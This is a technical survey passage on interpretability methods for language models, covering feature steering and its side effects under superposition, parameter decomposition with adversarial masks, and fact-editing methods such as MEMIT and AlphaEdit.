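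Suppose the logit difference between "women" and "men" starts at −4. If each unit of $\alpha_R$ adds 0.5 and each unit of $-\alpha_C$ adds 0.3, setting $\alpha_R = 6$ and $\alpha_C = -6$ brings it to $-4 + 3 + 1.8 = 0.8$, and the answer changes. But vectors that add only 0.1 per unit would also change the answer at strengths of 30 and −30, because $-4 + 3 + 3 = 2$. With a sweep this wide, even vectors that influence the answer weakly can succeed. If the strengths vary in whole steps, the sweep also allows 900 combinations, and only one of them has to work. At high strengths, the added vectors may dominate the residual stream, so that the output mostly reflects them.

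A fairer test would choose the strengths on some prompts and apply them unchanged to others. It would also run the same sweep on random vectors of the same length and on vectors from unrelated features that promote the same word. The reasoning features are missing or weak where the models fail, which supports the explanation independently of the sweep, though only as a correlation.

Harrasse and colleagues used more natural strengths in their experiment on switching languages. They set the late-layer features for one language to zero and added those for another, using the activity levels from a translated prompt. This substantially improved the rank of the word in the target language, but making it the top prediction usually required editing more features or sweeping the strengths again. The results at natural strengths are better evidence that these features help select the output language,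 and the partial success suggests that other parts of the model contribute too.

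## Side effects when features overlap

Adding a feature's vector to the residual stream can also change the readings of other features, because features in superposition have overlapping directions.

Suppose features A and B have the unit-length directions $d_A = (1, 0)$ and $d_B = (0.2, 0.98)$, whose inner product is 0.2. A feature's reading is the inner product of its direction with the activation. If only B is active, with strength 2, the activation is $(0.4, 1.96)$ and B's reading is 2. Adding 3 units of A changes the activation to $(3.4, 1.96)$ and raises B's reading to 2.6, although the experimenter meant to change only A. The increase is the size of the edit times the overlap, $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

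### When fifty edits add up or cancel

If an experimenter adds an amount $\alpha_i$ of every feature $i$ in a set $S$, the reading of an unedited feature $j$ changes by

$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\, (d_i \cdot d_j).$$

Suppose the experimenter adds one unit of each of 50 features, and each has an overlap of 0.2 or −0.2 with B. If all the overlaps are positive, B's reading rises by $50 \times 0.2 = 10$. If half are positive and half negative, it doesn't change. If the signs are random, the typical change is $0.2 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 1.4$. The disturbance grows in proportion to the number of edits when the overlaps share a sign, but in proportion to the square root of that number when the signs are random.

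Even small overlaps can cause large side effects when a dictionary has many features. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space typically have an overlap of about 0.036, so 50 edits would typically shift another feature by about 0.25. If the shifts across 65,536 features were independent and normally distributed, the largest increase would be about 1.1, slightly more than the experimenter added to each chosen feature. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) therefore studies the largest disturbance among the unedited features, which it calls ghost features.

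Steering vectors, which researchers compute to push a model towards some trait, can overlap by much more than 0.036. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic one. If the vectors have unit length, adding the first pair moves the activation 0.55 units along each direction instead of 1, and adding the second pair moves it 1.46 units. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that adding two vectors works when they are nearly orthogonal and becomes less reliable as their cosine rises. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), applying two vectors at once weakened the intended traits by at least 15% with every method tested, and many outputs became somewhat incoherent. Interference between the vectors could explain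 this, but so could a larger total disturbance.

### Overlap between features that rarely occur together

Two features with similar directions can't disturb each other in normal use if they are never active on the same token. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore measure what they call effective interference:

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}.$$

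Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap of the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activities when they are. A pair with an overlap of 0.2 that is active together on 1% of tokens, with an average product of 10, scores 0.02. A pair with an overlap of 0.02 that is active together on 50% of tokens, with the same average product, scores 0.1, five times as much.

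Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M and found that overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Their explanation is that training separates features that occur together and lets the others overlap. They also found that positive and negative interactions can partly cancel, so a small total can hide large interactions. When they let the encoder's directions differ from the decoder's, the two kinds together amounted to about 40 to 50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, but the net amount was only 15 to 25%. In these autoencoders, features that often occurred together could have similar decoder directions while each feature's encoder barely responded to the other. The overlap between decoder directions therefore doesn't determine how much one feature changes another's reading.

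They caution that their measure doesn't show whether an interaction helps or harms the model's behaviour. It also reflects how often features occur in ordinary text. A joint edit can switch on two features that never occur together, so an overlap that was harmless before the edit may matter after it. Geometry may therefore be a better guide to strong artificial edits than to normal operation, but this measure alone can't test that.

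### Training features to be nearly orthogonal

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, give a bound on the error that overlap can cause. They compare an ideal edit, which changes one feature by $\delta$ and leaves the others alone, with the edit as the model reads it. In their simplified model, the squared difference between the two sets of output probabilities, averaged over all $d$ features, is at most

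$$\tfrac12\lVert A\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert (G-I)Z\rVert^2 \;+\; \tfrac12\lVert A\rVert^2\,\delta^2\,(d-1)\,\mu.$$

The matrix $A$ converts feature activities $Z$ into output scores. $G$ contains the inner products of all pairs of directions and would equal the identity matrix $I$ if no features overlapped. The left-hand term is present even without an edit. The right-hand term comes from the edit and grows with the edit's squared size and with $\mu$, the average squared overlap between two different features.

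This term can't be zero when a dictionary has more features than dimensions. The Welch bound, a standard limit, implies that $(d-1)\mu$ is at least $d/m - 1$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. With 65,536 features in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, that is about 27. The average overlap can be tiny, but every edit still touches thousands of features. A real autoencoder keeps only the strongest activities, so it can filter out many small disturbances, but the bound doesn't include this filtering. The bound also covers only edits to one feature at a time. For a joint edit, we have to sum the disturbances at each feature before squaring, so they can cancel or reinforce one another, as in the example with 50 edits.

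To reduce the overlap, they fine-tuned an autoencoder with 65,536 features on maths problems, using the loss

$$\frac{\lVert \hat x - x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2.$$

Computing every overlap at each step would take a lot of compute, so the researchers sampled 1,024 features at random each time. They then froze the feature directions, inserted the autoencoder halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it. Stronger penalties reduced overlap without significantly changing accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems. The comparison model had the same autoencoder and fine-tuning but no penalty, so this result doesn't show whether the procedure as a whole reduced accuracy.

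The researchers tested how precise the edits were by swapping names in 30 maths problems about men. They found twelve features for male first names. In each problem, they switched off the feature for the original name and added the feature for one of the other eleven, which gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in 62.2% of solutions without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest one. Accuracy on the problems was about the same in both models.

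The evidence for fewer side effects is thinner. It comes from measuring what share of the original solution's tokens reappeared in the same order after the swap, and how much the mix of active features changed.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Original tokens kept in order | Change in active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

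The strongest penalty did slightly better than none on both measures, but the two weaker ones did worse. If less overlap simply caused fewer side effects, the results should have improved steadily as the penalty increased. Keeping accuracy unchanged is also an easy test to pass, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the person's name, as the researchers acknowledge. The larger gain is in making the intended change happen.

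### Predicting side effects before an edit

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tried to identify features that are safe to edit in existing dictionaries, which avoids the work of retraining a model around its dictionary. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added one unit of the feature's direction at the last token of many texts and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is the average cosine between the change in the logits on each text and the mean change over all the texts, so it is 1 if the feature always pushes the output in the same direction. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer whose activity changes by more than 0.05.

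The predictors, which require no intervention, describe how closely a feature's nearest neighbours crowd its direction, how often the feature is active, which features are active with it, and how strongly its direction directly affects the logits. Duan fitted a regression on four-fifths of the features and predicted the rest, repeating this until every feature had a prediction. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured outcomes, leaving out predictors based on how strongly a feature is active.

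| Model | Stability | Spread, from geometry alone | Spread, from all these predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.554 | 0.512 | 0.556 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.087 | 0.613 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.396 | 0.329 | 0.381 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.447 | 0.540 | 0.631 |

These correlations are moderate, and even 0.631 leaves about 60% of the variation in the ranks unexplained. Geometry alone predicts nearly as well as all the predictors combined in GPT-2 small but is almost useless in Pythia. This is further evidence that overlap alone doesn't determine the side effects. The count of disturbed features also partly reflects how strong a feature's effects are in general. In Pythia and Llama, the best single predictor of the count was the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits.

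A more practical test corrects for this by dividing the count by the size of the effect. Duan ranked features that the regression had not seen and compared the supposedly cleanest with the messiest on new text. The clean group's spread was 13% lower in GPT-2 small, 26% lower in Llama and 4% lower in Gemma, but Pythia showed no reliable difference. The clean group's stability was higher in GPT-2 small (0.610 against 0.538) and Pythia (0.879 against 0.803), but not reliably higher in Llama or Gemma. The groups contained only 25 to 32 features each, and Duan steered with one feature at a time. In GPT-2 small, the difference in spread shrank when the edit was twice as strong, so a feature that is clean in a small edit may not be clean in a large one.

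### The same feature on different prompts

In Gemma and Llama, even the features predicted to be clean had a stability of only about 0.2. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined this inconsistency in more detail in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B on up to 64 prompts where it was active, recorded how every logit changed, and tested whether the changes shared a direction. The experiment used three kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features.

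Of the features involved in recalling which country a city is in, 10,632 had enough data to analyse. Only 25 had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. About 19% had effects confined to a few dimensions, and most of the others had no recognisable pattern. Features active in tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt had even less consistent effects. Of 239 such features, three had effects in a consistent direction and three had effects confined to a few dimensions. This makes sense for copying, since a feature that helps copy "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another has to raise different logits.

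These counts depend on the thresholds used to define a pattern, and all come from one layer of one model. But they show why inner products between feature directions can't fully predict side effects. Removing a feature always changes the activation along the same line, but later layers turn that change into different outputs on different prompts. Two edits could therefore cancel on one prompt and add up on another.

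A set of features can reliably matter to a task even when its members have inconsistent effects. Hoang and colleagues jointly zeroed the features that were active in nearly all examples of each task, and compared the result with zeroing 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features were active. Matched sets are a better control than random features that are usually inactive. In one autoencoder, removing nine features lowered accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. Across tasks and autoencoders, the matched sets ranged from 4 to 78 features and lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 7.9 points. The largest set lowered it by only 5.6 points, but because the tasks and autoencoders differed, these figures don't show how quickly side effects grow with the number of features removed.

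### Removing knowledge with one feature or many

Researchers have tried to make models forget hazardous biology by clamping features, which means setting them to a fixed value, usually negative, whenever they are active. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) clamped a single feature related to evolution and adaptation, then tested the model on one question from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The added loss on 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text was very small, and scores on unrelated MMLU exams did not fall at clamped values down to −30. Stronger clamping barely changed the answer probabilities further, and the added loss stayed low even though it grew by several orders of magnitude. Clamping random features that were active on the same prompt either failed to remove the knowledge or removed it with large side effects.

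*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) clamped varying numbers of features at once. It tested the model on the biology part of WMDP and on MMLU exams in college biology, computer science, US history, geography and human ageing. The overall score, called alignment, seemed best with no more than 50 features. Another version used the chosen features only to detect the unwanted topic, then clamped a single feature associated with refusal, which avoids combining many edits.

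Adding more features can also make steering less effective. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered two models with 100 to 1,500 features at a time. As the number of features grew, success usually rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. On Gemma-2-9B, *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found single features that changed more answers than all the selected features together. However, overlap can help, since similar directions can reinforce the intended change as well as unwanted ones. When Liu and colleagues replaced some of the chosen features with close neighbours of the top-ranked ones, success at changing the sentiment of Llama-2-7B's text rose from 59.7% to 62.7%, with almost the same fluency.

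None of these experiments isolates whether damage grows faster than the number of edited features. Adding lower-ranked features changes which features are in the set as well as how many there are, and the single-feature and many-feature removals used different procedures. A simple calculation shows why the answer probably depends on overlap. If an experimenter adds one unit of each of $n$ features, and every pair has overlap $\rho$, the squared length of the total change is

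$$n + n(n-1)\rho.$$

For small edits, KL divergence grows roughly as the square of the edit's size. If later layers were equally sensitive to every direction, changing 50 orthogonal features by the same amount would produce 50 times the KL divergence of changing one. With an overlap of 0.2 between every pair, it would produce $50 + 490 = 540$ times as much. Features chosen for the same topic may well overlap positively, so KL divergence could plausibly grow faster than the number of features, but this calculation is not a reliable guide to strong edits. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), doubling the strength of an edit multiplied the ratio of altered to original perplexity by 1.60 with one autoencoder and by 4.34 with another.

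A direct test would keep the strength of each edit fixed and add features from one topic in many random orders, measuring loss on general text and scores on unrelated exams after each addition. Averaging over the orders would separate the effect of how many features are edited from the effect of which ones. Repeating the test with features that overlap less but have similar individual effects would show how much of any faster growth in side effects comes from overlap.

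## Requiring the output to survive every combination of ablations

The usual test of a circuit removes everything outside it at once, so it can miss parts that cancel each other. Suppose the logit difference on some prompt is 5, and two parts outside the proposed circuit contribute +3 and −3 to it. Removing both leaves it at 5, so neither seems to matter. But removing only the first lowers it to 2, and removing only the second raises it to 8.

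A stricter test requires the output to stay the same whichever of the supposedly unneeded parts the experimenter removes, wholly or partly. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the fractions of the two parts that remain, the logit difference is

$$5 + 3m_A - 3m_B, \qquad 0 \le m_A, m_B \le 1.$$

The usual test compares the intact model at (1, 1) with only one other point, (0, 0). The stricter test covers the whole square, where the logit difference ranges from 2 to 8. With thousands of parts, the square becomes a cube with thousands of dimensions, which is too large to check in full. Parameter decomposition instead uses the requirement as a training objective when splitting a network's weights into parts.

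### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Their method (SPD) is the basis of adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a language model in 2026. In VPD, each matrix is

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

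A subcomponent reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. For example, if $v_c = (1, 0)$ and $u_c = (0, 2)$, the activation $(3, 1)$ produces the output $(0, 6)$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. VPD always treats $\Delta$ as removable, whereas Marks and colleagues kept their autoencoders' reconstruction errors in the model.

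A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, predicts the causal importance of each one at each token. This is a number $g$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that an experimenter can remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the output, and 1 means that all of it must stay. During training, each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

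The mask is always 1 if $g = 1$, lies between 0.4 and 1 if $g = 0.4$, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if $g = 0$. Training lowers the importances as far as it can while keeping the output close to the original for different values of $r$. In the example with +3 and −3, giving both parts an importance of 0 would allow outputs from 2 to 8, so training has to raise both.

Bushnaq and colleagues give an example of what could go wrong without this requirement. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text alone, and mark that set as unimportant on all other texts. One more set, always marked unimportant, would make all the sets sum to the original weights. Keeping only the weights marked important would then reproduce the model's output on every training text, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that explains nothing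 about the model. Turning on the weights for a second text as well would reveal the problem, because they would disrupt the output on the first.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's behaviour on one prompt and a second set explains it on another, the combined set should explain both, because including subcomponents that are unimportant for a prompt doesn't disrupt the output.

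However, it doesn't detect redundancy. If either A or B alone is enough, giving A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0 passes every permitted test, because A always stays on. Training also favours this answer over marking both as important, so the description leaves out B. Wang and colleagues' completeness test could still reveal the omission.

### From random masks to worst-case masks

SPD draws $r$ at random for each subcomponent, so any combination can occur. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested it only on toy models with known mechanisms, which it recovered. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended it to a two-layer transformer trained on an induction task. It found the expected two-step circuit and reproduced the output almost exactly, although the first layer's attention pattern differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.385. Christensen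 and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences about athletes. They warn that with so little data, the decomposition can use otherwise unused subcomponents for new computations that the original model never performed.

Random masks become less informative as the number of parts grows. Suppose 50 unimportant parts each contribute +0.1 to a score and another 50 each contribute −0.1. Their total is zero whether all of them are kept or removed. Uniformly random masks typically shift the score by about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. Keeping all the positive parts and removing all the negative ones shifts it by 5, but random sampling will practically never produce that combination.

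VPD therefore also searches for harmful masks. It starts from some values of $r$ and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most increases the KL divergence from the original output, keeping them between 0 and 1. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this search, they could later find masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

The full training objective has five terms:

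| Term | What it penalises | Also in SPD? |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output under random masks | Yes |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output under masks chosen to do harm | No |
| Importance minimality | The total importance given to subcomponents | Yes |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | No |
| Weight difference | The squared size of $\Delta$ | Yes |

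SPD also has a reconstruction term that masks one layer at a time. VPD replaces it with a term that masks a random selection of the matrices in each run.

The importance term sums $|g|^p$ over all subcomponents and tokens. Training starts with $p = 2$, so an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the term. By the end, $p$ is 0.4 and the same importance adds about 0.40, which pushes small values to zero.

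The frequency term favours splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs. If $s$ is the sum of $|g|^p$ for one subcomponent over a batch of text, the term adds $s\log_2(1+s)$. A subcomponent that is fully important on eight tokens adds 25.4, whereas two that are each fully important on four of those tokens add 18.6 in total. The importance term is 8 in both cases, so it does not favour the split. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, and say they lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

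### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, but not its embedding or unembedding. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were still live at the end of training, meaning their average importance was more than one in a million. On average, 205 subcomponents, or about 2% of the live ones, had an importance above zero at any one position.

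| What stays on (without $\Delta$) | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random masks did less damage than removing all the unimportant subcomponents, which makes sense because a subcomponent with zero importance keeps half its strength on average under a random mask. Removing them all at once can miss subcomponents whose effects cancel out, but it changes the model as much as the masks allow. Here, this test showed that the subcomponents marked unimportant matter somewhat as a group.

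Bushnaq and colleagues compare the 8 to 27% of training compute that VPD recovered with the whole model decomposed to the 10% that Gao and colleagues recovered after replacing one layer of GPT-4's activations. They caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well. The models also differ enormously in size.

They could easily have improved the results for keeping only the important parts by training on that measure directly. They chose not to because a decomposition can score well on it without capturing the model's computation. The network that predicts importance takes all the model's activations as input, so its choice of which parts to keep could in principle encode the answer by itself.

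The worst-case results are much poorer. For each batch of 128 texts, the researchers searched for harmful masks from scratch:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A uniform guess over the model's vocabulary would produce a divergence of at most 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, removing only supposedly unimportant pieces made the output far worse than that. The search gives only a lower limit on the worst case, since a better search might find equally harmful masks in fewer steps.

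### A bracket that seems easy to predict

The choice of test can strongly affect which circuit is found. After "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that could make this prediction, and found one with 14 members when they required only that it work with everything else off. That set failed completely when they searched for harmful combinations of the other subcomponents. For a similar prediction earlier in the prompt, a circuit selected with worst-case masks had 162 subcomponents.

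They then removed the circuit's subcomponents from the output matrix of one attention layer. In the original model, this lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. In the circuit selected with worst-case masks, the probability fell to 0.021 under worst-case masks but stayed near 1 in the usual test, which turns off everything outside the circuit. The usual test would therefore have suggested that the prediction didn't need these subcomponents, although the original model depended on them heavily.

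VPD also found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing their interaction eliminated this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. One head mostly attends to the previous token, but a researcher who ablated only that head would have missed the others.

### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLPs with transcoders. Transcoders trained the standard way, to reproduce activations, raised the loss more than VPD did for the same number of active parts, and this held for three ways of counting the parts. But only VPD had been trained on the model's final output, so the comparison favoured VPD.

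They therefore trained transcoders on the final output as well. In one version, each transcoder received the original model's activations as input. In another, it received activations already altered by the transcoders before it. They then tested each version on both kinds of input. The table gives the rise in loss for transcoders that each replace one MLP. The rise is smallest where the training and test inputs match.

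| Method | Tested on original inputs | Tested on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered inputs | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer had a general advantage. The best transcoders outperformed it on the kind of input they were trained on, but failed badly on the other kind. Those trained on altered inputs had apparently learned to correct one another's errors as well as imitate the MLPs, so their final output was good even though their computation differed from the original model's.

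VPD's stability is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems, because its training masks random selections of matrices by random amounts, which already covers conditions like those in both tests. A fairer comparison would include transcoders trained on a mixture of original and altered inputs. The VPD figures are higher than the rise of 0.23 in the earlier table, even though only the MLPs changed here, so the two evaluations must differ in some other way.

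Another comparison measured how a method's pieces change when it has more of them to use. Among the features of a transcoder with about 4,000 features per layer, 57.0% had more than one close match in a version with about 32,000, a sign that the larger version had split them. When VPD's capacity rose eightfold, only 2.7% of its subcomponents had more than one close match, and the number of live subcomponents hardly changed. VPD's pieces still varied between runs with different random seeds, where the closest matches among its rank-one matrices had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28.

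### Editing emoticons by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon but little to the same character elsewhere. They changed what one of them writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

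The edit leaves the reading direction $v$ alone and replaces the writing direction $u$ with one that raises the logit of "o":

$$W' = W - \left(u + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o\rVert}\right)v^\top.$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction for "o" in the unembedding matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons. The edit required no training and made "o" more likely in the intended contexts.

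The researchers measured side effects by computing the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on text from the whole dataset where the subcomponent was unimportant. For comparison, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix, to make the model predict "o" while penalising changes to the surrounding tokens.

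With ten training examples, LoRA gave a better trade-off than the hand edit near emoticons but a worse one on the wider dataset. With 947, it was better in both cases. Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, says in its *Paper Summary* that the edit's side effects are about as low as fine-tuning's, but acknowledges that a performance gap remains.

The researchers call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task where the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also used the first editing method they tried. The new writing direction passes through one more layer before the output, and choosing a direction that avoids disturbing that layer might reduce side effects. The result is encouraging for cases with little labelled data, but it doesn't test whether the method can edit behaviours spread over many subcomponents.

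### How much robustness to require

The strongest reason to demand so much robustness is that researchers don't know in advance which parts they will want to remove. Someone erasing a model's knowledge of biology, for example, will remove many subcomponents together and needs to know that the model will still work on other subjects. If removing some combination of parts labelled "unimportant" can ruin the output, the label is wrong for at least that combination.

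However, complete robustness may be the wrong goal. When features or circuits overlap, the inactive ones each add a little noise to the computation. If the 100 parts in the earlier example represent this noise, their positive and negative contributions normally cancel, but a search that keeps only the positive ones shifts the score by 5. To prevent this, a decomposition would have to mark inactive circuits as important, so it would no longer briefly describe what the model does on a particular prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues would rather accept a description that fails under very rare combinations of ablations. They concede that such a description is only mostly faithful, because the inactive circuits have some effect.

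They compromise by looking for faults that affect many texts. When they evaluate a decomposition, the search must use the same $r$ for a given subcomponent across all 128 texts in a batch, so it can't tailor the ablation to the noise in one text. Someone removing a model's knowledge of biology would also choose subcomponents for reasons unrelated to the noise on some other prompt. The researchers therefore suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that people are likely to perform, on the inputs they care about.

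This is a sensible standard for editing, but a divergence of 25 nats is still a problem. The search reached that figure under the restriction on $r$, so noise in individual texts probably doesn't explain it. Applying the harmful masks from one batch to new texts would help identify the cause. If the damage persisted, the decomposition would have a systematic fault, whereas if most of it disappeared, the search would have exploited chance features of the first batch. Bushnaq and colleagues think substantially more robustness is achievable.

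The requirement may also be too strict when the method splits a single mechanism into parts. Suppose the parts contributing +3 and −3 always act together as one mechanism. Removing only one of them then produces a model that no sensible edit would create. VPD trains rank-one pieces first and groups them into larger components only afterwards, so it requires the output to survive removing the pieces separately. Bushnaq and colleagues don't yet know whether this causes problems in practice.

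### What a small model leaves untested

VPD depends on most subcomponents being unimportant on most tokens. In a reply to comments on their paper, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position. The two subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens are already important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. A larger model might have many more such mechanisms, possibly including the ones researchers most want to understand.

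The compute required is another obstacle. The network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, calculated from its published dimensions, or roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The researchers expect that larger models will need a larger prediction network, and that deeper models may need more search steps.

Early evidence from larger models is discouraging. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tested VPD on GPT-2 small and two larger models while proposing a rival method. On the larger models, VPD's subcomponents scored near chance for interpretability, even when the test ignored low importances. Adding the ablation and weight-matching objectives of Bushnaq and colleagues had mixed effects on VPD and generally made the rival method worse. Poor tuning could explain some of this, since VPD's results are sensitive to several training settings.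 Still, the clear subcomponents found in a four-layer model may not appear in a large one.

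## Editing many stored facts while protecting the rest

Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote their emoticon subcomponents by hand and could only measure the side effects afterwards. Methods for editing stored facts try to preserve the model's other knowledge when calculating the new weights. This is necessary because a user may want to change thousands of facts, such as the names of office-holders, without retraining the model.

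### An MLP layer as a store of keys and values

These methods change the last weight matrix of an MLP, $W$. Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the last token of the name, the MLP's neuron activities form a vector $k$, and $W$ turns it into the MLP's output, $Wk$. These methods treat $k$ as a key that identifies the subject and $Wk$ as the value stored under it. Making the model answer "baseball" means changing $W$ so that this key gets a new value while the values for other keys stay the same.

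MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, changes many values in one calculation. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the old keys, those of $K_1$ the keys of the facts to edit, and those of $M_1$ the values wanted for them. MEMIT assumes that training has already made $W$ the best least-squares fit to the old keys and their values. The best change $\Delta$ then minimises

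$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - M_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K_0\rVert^2.$$

The left-hand term fits the new facts, and the right-hand term penalises any change in what the old keys retrieve. With $R = M_1 - WK_1$ for the gap between the wanted and current values, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(\Delta K_1 - R)K_1^\top + \Delta K_0K_0^\top = 0,$$

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\left(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

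Nobody has a list of a model's old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $K_0K_0^\top$ from a sample of text and multiply it by a weight, typically 15,000, that controls how strongly the edit preserves the old associations. They use gradient descent to find value vectors that make the model predict the new answers. They then divide the change about equally among several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters).

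### One new key and one protected key

Suppose a value is a single number, so $\Delta$ is a row of two numbers. The protected key is $(1, 0)$, and storing the new fact requires raising its value by 1. If the new key is $(0, 1)$, the two keys are orthogonal and MEMIT gives $\Delta = (0, 1)$. The new value rises by 1 and the protected value stays the same.

Now let the new key be $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with the protected one. An update along the new key that ignored the protected one would be $\Delta = (0.6, 0.8)$, which would raise the protected value by 0.6. MEMIT instead gives $\Delta = (0, 1.25)$, which raises the new value by $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$ and leaves the protected value unchanged. However, this update is larger, so it may do more harm to unprotected keys.

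Protected keys therefore force a compromise when they leave no direction free, and overlap alone is not enough. If $(0, 1)$ is also protected, MEMIT gives $(0.3, 0.4)$, which raises the new value by only 0.5 and changes the protected values by 0.3 and 0.4.

### Confining the update to free directions

AlphaEdit rules out this compromise. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, compute a matrix $P$ that keeps only the directions orthogonal to every protected key, known as the null space. They then restrict the update to the form $\Delta P$. Since $\Delta P K_0 = 0$,

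$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

and the protected keys retrieve exactly what they did before. The preservation term is no longer necessary, and the method minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - M_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2.$$

Here $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits. The objective penalises changes to their outputs but doesn't guarantee that they stay the same. The last term limits the size of the update. In the example with one protected key, the only free direction is $(0, 1)$, and if we ignore the size limit, AlphaEdit gives the same answer as MEMIT, $(0, 1.25)$. With two protected keys, no direction is free, so AlphaEdit can't write the fact.

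A real layer is closer to the second case. Fang and colleagues take their protected keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, far more than the layer has dimensions, so the keys probably use every direction at least slightly. The method therefore treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^\top$ is at most 0.01, which makes the protection approximate even for the sampled facts.

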